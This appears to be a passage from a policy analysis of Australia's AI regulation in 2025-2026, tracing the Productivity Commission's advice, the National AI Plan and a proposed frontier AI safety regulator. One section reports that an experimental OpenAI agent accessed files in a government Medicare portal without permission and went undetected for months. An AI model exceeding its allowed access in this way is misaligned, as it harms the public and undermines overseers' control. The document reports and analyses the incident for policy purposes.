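Business groups were more favourable. In *Productivity Commission provides the right middle ground on AI regulation*, the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, said the Commission was right to rely on existing laws and called its approach a "sensible middle ground". Its chief executive, Bran Black, made the statement in the Business Council's name, and there is no sign that the Tech Council signed it. In 2024 the two councils and ten other industry associations wrote to the government to criticise its cost-benefit analysis of privacy reforms, but that letter is not evidence of the Tech Council's view of the pause.

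Not everyone in technology supported the pause, and ACS objected to it. BSA, which lobbies for software companies, had asked in June for a text and data mining exception and "a clear and narrow definition of high-risk AI" (*Australia*, 2025). By asking for a narrow definition, BSA was trying to limit the rules for high-risk AI rather than stop the government's work on them.

### What happened at the roundtable

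Treasurer Jim Chalmers had indicated a preference before either Farquhar or the Commission spoke. In June, the Australian Financial Review's *Treasurer Jim Chalmers Backs Light-Touch AI Rules in Productivity Push* (2025) reported that Chalmers favoured minimal regulation, which put him closer to business than to the unions. On 6 August, the day after the interim report, he described a "middle path" between people who would "let AI rip" and people who "pretend that we can just turn back the clock", in the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, 7.30, ABC* (2025).

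Almost any policy, including the guardrails, would fit between those two extremes. The department had presented the guardrails as a risk-based plan, while the Business Council now described the advice to pause them as the "middle".

The roundtable took place at Parliament House from 19 to 21 August. Its purpose was to build consensus on productivity, economic resilience and the budget, according to the Australian Treasury's *Economic Reform Roundtable*, so AI was one subject among many. Attendance was by invitation, and participants included Farquhar, ACTU secretary Sally McManus, Reserve Bank governor Michele Bullock and independent MP Allegra Spender.

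The Guardian (2025) reported that on the first day, participants acknowledged that AI could raise productivity, but some worried about who would benefit and wanted workers to be central to its introduction. Union leaders called for a levy on business to pay for training. Spender said participants agreed that workers needed training to adapt, including in how to use AI. Agreement was easier on training than on regulation, since Farquhar had also asked for new training schemes, though his speech did not propose a levy.

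The best-known result came from an informal conversation between Farquhar and McManus on the second day. McManus told reporters the next day that there was agreement to make a serious attempt at a model that would pay people for what they produce. As she described it, the understanding was about paying creators and did not deal with high-risk AI, the guardrails or the unions' other demands. The Australian Financial Review (2025) nevertheless presented the conversation as having defused the issue of AI regulation.

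It also left the central copyright question open. Fair use lets a company copy without permission or payment, so a promise to pay creators is hard to reconcile with Farquhar's original request. A compulsory licence might have accommodated both, since it lets companies copy without permission but makes them pay. But McManus described only an intention to work on a model. Capital Brief's *Copyright is critical but it won't fix productivity* called it a "supposed breakthrough" and argued that copyright was not the main issue for AI or productivity.

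At the end of the roundtable, Chalmers committed the government to reviewing whether AI needed new laws or could fit within existing ones, and to speeding up a national plan for using the technology, according to SBS's *Australia may have made an AI policy 'breakthrough'*. As the Commission had recommended, the review would consider existing law first. Neither commitment formally paused the guardrails, though it would have been odd for the government to legislate for them while it was still reviewing whether Australia needed new laws.

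### Did the Commission follow industry's agenda?

Digital rights groups thought the Commission had sided with large technology companies. Digital Rights Watch's *Productivity Commission promotes big tech’s regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025) said the Commission had "swallowed the AI marketing hype". Electronic Frontiers Australia's *EFA slams Trump style AI deregulation* called the interim report a "free kick" to Big Tech and blamed the influence of American deregulation under President Trump.

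The Commission had set out most of its argument in early 2024, a year before Trump returned to office, which is evidence against the American explanation. Farquhar's speech is also unlikely to have had much effect on the report, which came out six days later. On copyright, the Commission had some influence on Farquhar, who cited its 2016 recommendation in support of changing the law.

Farquhar repeated the Council's estimate of up to $115 billion a year. Its similarity to the Commission's $116 billion is a coincidence, because the Commission had derived its own figure from Acemoglu's.

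Critics can also point to the Productivity Commission's choice of sources. Before the interim report, the Commission met Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Tech Council, as well as the ACTU, the consumer group CHOICE and the Copyright Agency. The inquiry participants cited in the report's passage on copyright all came from the creative side. But on the harm done by regulatory uncertainty, the report relied on the Australian Information Industry Association, MYOB, the health company Montu and the bank Westpac. For evidence that large organisations already managed AI's risks, it cited mostly companies, including Atlassian, Microsoft and Salesforce.

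Companies are an obvious source of evidence on investment, but they also have an interest in the answer. Some gave the pause less support than one would expect from the Commission's argument. MYOB, for instance, had asked for details of the guardrails, which a pause would have delayed. Montu feared "regulatory overreach" but also said a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own".

The Human Technology Institute made a more measured criticism than the digital rights groups. It wrote in UTS's *Australia can adopt a third way on artificial intelligence* (2025) that the interim report "isn't exactly anti-regulation", but that the Commission was more explicit about the legal protections it disliked than those it liked. The privacy chapter supports this criticism. The Commission opposed a right to have personal information deleted, citing objections from companies such as Telstra, Optus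 and AGL, and proposed an optional alternative to the existing privacy rules. By December it had replaced that option with a duty on all regulated organisations to handle personal information fairly and reasonably.

The interim report cites the Council on office uses of AI and, through the joint letter, on the cost-benefit analysis of privacy reforms, but not on the guardrails. Industry more broadly may still have influenced the pause, which was the main new part of the Commission's position in 2025. Much of the new evidence for the pause came from the medical-devices review and from companies' and lobby groups' answers to the May questionnaire.

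## What became of the advice, from the final report to a proposed AI safety regulator

On 2 December 2025, the government released a National AI Plan that relied on existing law. Eight days later, the Commission sent the Treasurer its final report. By then the government had moved away from the guardrails, and the report no longer contained a separate recommendation to pause them.

### The National AI Plan

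The Plan's chapter on risk, the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, makes existing law "the foundation" for dealing with harms from AI and leaves each regulator responsible for AI in its own field. It does not mention the mandatory guardrails. At the launch, a journalist asked the industry minister, Ayres, whether the law could keep up "with the guardrails effectively removed". Ayres answered, in *Doorstop to announce the National Artificial Intelligence Plan, Sydney*, that businesses still had voluntary guardrails and that Australian law already applied to AI. The law firm MinterEllison concluded in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that there would be no standalone AI Act and that the government would not mandate the guardrails.

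The government set the mandatory guardrails proposal aside without saying what would revive it, which went further than the Commission's August draft, which had asked for a pause until the gap analyses were complete. But the government didn't make the explicit commitment the Commission wanted, to use AI-specific law only as a last resort, which it thought would give businesses more certainty. The Plan says instead that the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation is needed.

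The main new institution was an AI Safety Institute with $29.9 million in funding, according to CBA Newsroom's *Australia's National AI plan released by federal government* (2025). It is to study both "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how developers build it, and "downstream" harms to people when someone uses it. Regulators are to report gaps in the law to the Institute, which advises them and ministers. The AI Safety Institute is close to the national scientific body that the Gradient Institute had asked for. But the Plan describes testing, advice and coordination, and gives the new institute no power to compel companies.

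Little changed for the retailer with the CV-screening tool. Discrimination and privacy law still applied, and the National AI Centre had condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six "essential practices", which were also voluntary.

### What the Commission kept and what it changed

The final report has two recommendations on AI regulation where the draft had three. The one on gap analyses survived almost intact.

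The Commission also kept its recommendation that AI-specific law be a last resort, but loosened one of the two tests. In August, AI-specific rules were acceptable only if technology-neutral rules were not feasible. In the final version, they are also acceptable if technology-neutral rules "cannot adequately mitigate the risk of harm". The Commission gives cars as an example. Australia requires each vehicle model to meet design rules before anyone can import it, because the government judged that more general rules would not deal adequately with defects. Someone who wanted safety rules for advanced AI models could make much the same argument.

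In its final report, the Commission dropped the recommendation to pause work on the guardrails, which had already stopped. It instead added a sentence to the last-resort recommendation, specifying that this recommendation covers economy-wide regulation such as the EU's AI Act and the government's "previous proposal" for mandatory guardrails. The Commission still wanted the reviews to come first if the government ever returned to the guardrails. The August draft had been ambiguous about how long the government should wait, but in the final report the Commission said the government should consider AI-specific regulation after it has completed the reviews and made the necessary reforms.

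The Commission rejected the Human Technology Institute's proposal to develop the guardrails alongside a quick review. It replied that guardrails designed without the reviews' findings could not have clarified how old and new rules fitted together. This is a reasonable objection to finalising a law early, but a weaker one to drafting one, since the department could have revised a draft as findings came in.

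The final report also objects that the guardrails regulate processes, such as testing and record keeping, and so do not directly prevent harm. This objection is hard to reconcile with the Commission's praise for medical device regulation. If the TGA's rules closely parallel all ten guardrails, as the Commission had argued, they must regulate many of the same processes.

The Commission now calculated that OECD countries and US states with broad AI-specific laws produced about 35% of the OECD's GDP, those with narrow laws about 16%, and those with none about 49%. It still saw no international consensus for Australia to follow, but by these figures, jurisdictions producing about half of the OECD's GDP already had some AI-specific law, including a Californian law on the most advanced models.

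The final report is also more specific about the gaps that reviewers might find. AI might create a new harm, fall outside the wording of an existing law, make an illegal act much more common, or make it hard to establish who is liable. In the last case, a court might have to decide whether an AI system was acting as a company's agent, or what caused the harm when nobody can explain the system's output. The Commission thought the guardrails were too rigid for such varied problems and left the problems to the gap analyses.

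### The Council's view of the pause

The final report lists the Tech Council's submission on the interim report among ten from business and industry that favoured delaying mandatory rules until the gap analyses were complete. Others came from Amazon, the Business Council, National Australia Bank and Wesfarmers. Farquhar's speech had left the Tech Council's position open, but the list shows that it supported the substance of the pause, at least after the Commission had proposed it. The Commission cites one page of the submission without quoting it, so the Tech Council's reasons and any conditions are unclear.

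Opposition also came from outside the unions and digital rights groups. The Commission cites 14 opposing submissions, including one from the Governance Institute of Australia, which represents governance and risk professionals. Three other submissions, including the Law Council of Australia's, supported gap analyses but had reservations about delaying AI-specific law.

Searches found no Council statement on the National AI Plan or the final report, though the Council may have made one. Cyber Daily reported that another industry group, DIGI, which represents Google, Meta and TikTok, welcomed the Plan for "bringing clarity" to the government's approach.

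### How far the gap analyses had got

The Commission's case depended on agencies doing these reviews quickly and thoroughly. By December 2025 there was some progress:

- **Consumer law.** The Treasury had published its review, which was still outstanding in August. It found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for others, and suggested minor clarifications. One concerns the word "manufacturer", which is hard to apply when different companies supply the model and the finished product.
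- **Medical devices.** The TGA's review was already public in August. The definitions it left for further work included "manufacturer" and "sponsor".
- **Health care.** The Commission counted the health department's review as complete, but the Plan said it "is assessing" the effects of AI on health regulation.
- **Copyright.** The attorney-general's reference group was still consulting.

The Reserve Bank and the prudential regulator, which supervises banks and insurers, were monitoring AI but had not announced public reviews. The government paid for the finished reviews from nearly $40 million it had set aside in its 2024–25 budget, before the Commission began its inquiry. Neither the Plan nor the final report mentions a further review prompted by the August advice.

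Neither document reports an amendment to consumer or medical-devices law as a result of the reviews. The Plan says only that the government will consult the states and territories on the consumer law changes and make them "when appropriate". *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that some new privacy rules take effect on 10 December 2026, but they come from an Act passed in 2024.

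The Commission again recommended the TGA's review as a template, but suggested that future reviews also specify which harms need attention, what kind of change to consider and who should do the remaining work.

### From an AI office to a parliamentary inquiry

For the first half of 2026 the government kept to the Plan. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the Senate's 2024 inquiry on 1 April, about 16 months after the inquiry ended. In the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), the senators had asked for a new Act, the third of the department's legal routes, and for general-purpose models to be included on a list of high-risk uses. The government organised the overview of its response around the Plan's three goals of capturing AI's opportunities, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe.

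In mid-July Albanese announced an AI strategy with a new Office of AI, mandatory standards for large data centres and a proposed approach to copyright, according to Tarre (2026) in *Australia's tech leaders back Albanese's AI strategy*. The standards applied to the buildings that house AI computing, whereas the guardrails would have governed AI systems and their use. The Commission had used uncertainty as an argument for waiting, but several technology executives told Tarre that the same uncertainty had slowed boardroom decisions and that clearer regulation could remove it.

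On 20 August both houses of Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026), and within weeks it had an incident to investigate.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent accessed files in the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service Portal, a government health site, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026). An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. The government did not learn of the breach until September. Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

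OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the joint committee in October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), he said the company had added monitoring so staff could stop training if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to, and that it would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

The breach is a hard case for the Commission's method. A gap analysis starts from a use of AI, but here apparently no Australian business was using the system and no sector regulator was responsible for it. In 2025, the Gradient Institute had warned of this kind of problem with advanced models.

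The guardrails would not necessarily have prevented the breach. They would have required developers to test a system before release and monitor it afterwards, but this agent was still experimental. The duties to manage risk and secure the system might have helped, but only if the government had passed the law in time and written it to cover models still in development overseas.

The joint committee sent Albanese early advice in a letter on 12 October. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also proposed letting companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies got early access to them. The government faced accusations that it had vetted the letter, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

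### The proposed AI safety regulator

On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. A new regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke the rules, refused independent checks or failed to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would assess the models. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, reported that companies would also have to assess risks, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and disclose their safety frameworks. Sugue (2026), in *Australia to legislate safety rules for frontier AI*, added that they would have to report misaligned behaviour, where an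 AI system acts against its developers' intentions.

| | Guardrails, September 2024 | Frontier duties, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, plus general-purpose models | Developers of the most advanced models |
| What brings a system under the rules | Mainly the risk of its use | How advanced the model is |
| Outside checks | Conformity assessment, with the assessor undecided | Assessment by the AI Safety Institute |
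| Enforcement | Existing regulators or a new one, depending on the route | A new AI safety regulator |
| Duties to people affected by AI decisions | Tell them and let them challenge the result | None reported |

The proposal therefore revives part of the guardrails in a different form, including risk assessment, security and outside testing, and gives incident reporting much more prominence. But a company that sells CV-screening software would probably be exempt unless it had also built a frontier model, and so would the retailer, so a rejected applicant would gain nothing.

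Like the option that the Council and the Commission had both rejected in 2024, the proposal involves a new law with a new regulator. But its narrow scope avoids many of their objections. Frontier developers have no specialist regulator that the new one would duplicate, and most businesses would have no new duties.

It is less clear whether the proposal meets the Commission's last-resort test. The Commission wanted AI-specific rules only for particular uses, whereas the new duties would apply to a class of developer, whatever people use its models for. The government commissioned a rapid review of the breach and accepted all 18 recommendations, but it published only the recommendations. Albanese suggested that it withheld the rest for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot check how thoroughly the review considered technology-neutral alternatives.

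The recommendations point to a possible gap in liability. The review recommended that agencies consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model they developed from causing harm. The government accepted this recommendation, which means it agreed to examine the offence but not necessarily to create it. When asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

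As of November there was no bill. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) said the government had set no date for introducing one, while Mills expected legislation in early 2027.

The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people who could test the models and investigate serious incidents. The Australian Information Security Association, which represents cybersecurity professionals, wanted developers to face stronger legal accountability when their systems cause harm, according to *Australia urged to hold AI developers liable for harm* (Mitchell, 2026).

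### The joint committee's final report

The joint committee's final report, released later in November, made more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the report called for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and supported the AI safety regulator that Albanese had already announced. It also recommended a mechanism to help creators get paid when AI companies train on their work, with penalties for companies that do not comply.

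The committee heard that staff often feel managers impose AI on them at work. It recommended that the government encourage employers to consult workers earlier, which is a much weaker measure than a mandatory guardrail. None of the recommendations that Dynamic Business described would restore the ten guardrails for high-risk uses such as hiring, and all of them still needed a government decision.

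### The Council under Kate Cornick

In February 2026 the Council named Kate Cornick to succeed Kassabgi as chief executive, with Kassabgi becoming a special adviser to the board, and confirmed Farquhar as a director for three more years, according to IT Brief Australia's *Tech Council of Australia appoints new Chief Executive* (2026). Cornick had run LaunchVic, the Victorian Government's startup agency, and took over in May, according to CSIRO's *Dr Kate Cornick*.

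Searches found no evidence given by the Council to the joint committee and no Council response to the regulator proposal, though either may exist. The Council opposed a new Act and a single regulator in 2024, but it may view the November plan differently. Google, a member at the time, develops frontier models and would presumably face the new duties, while many other members only use or adapt models built by others.
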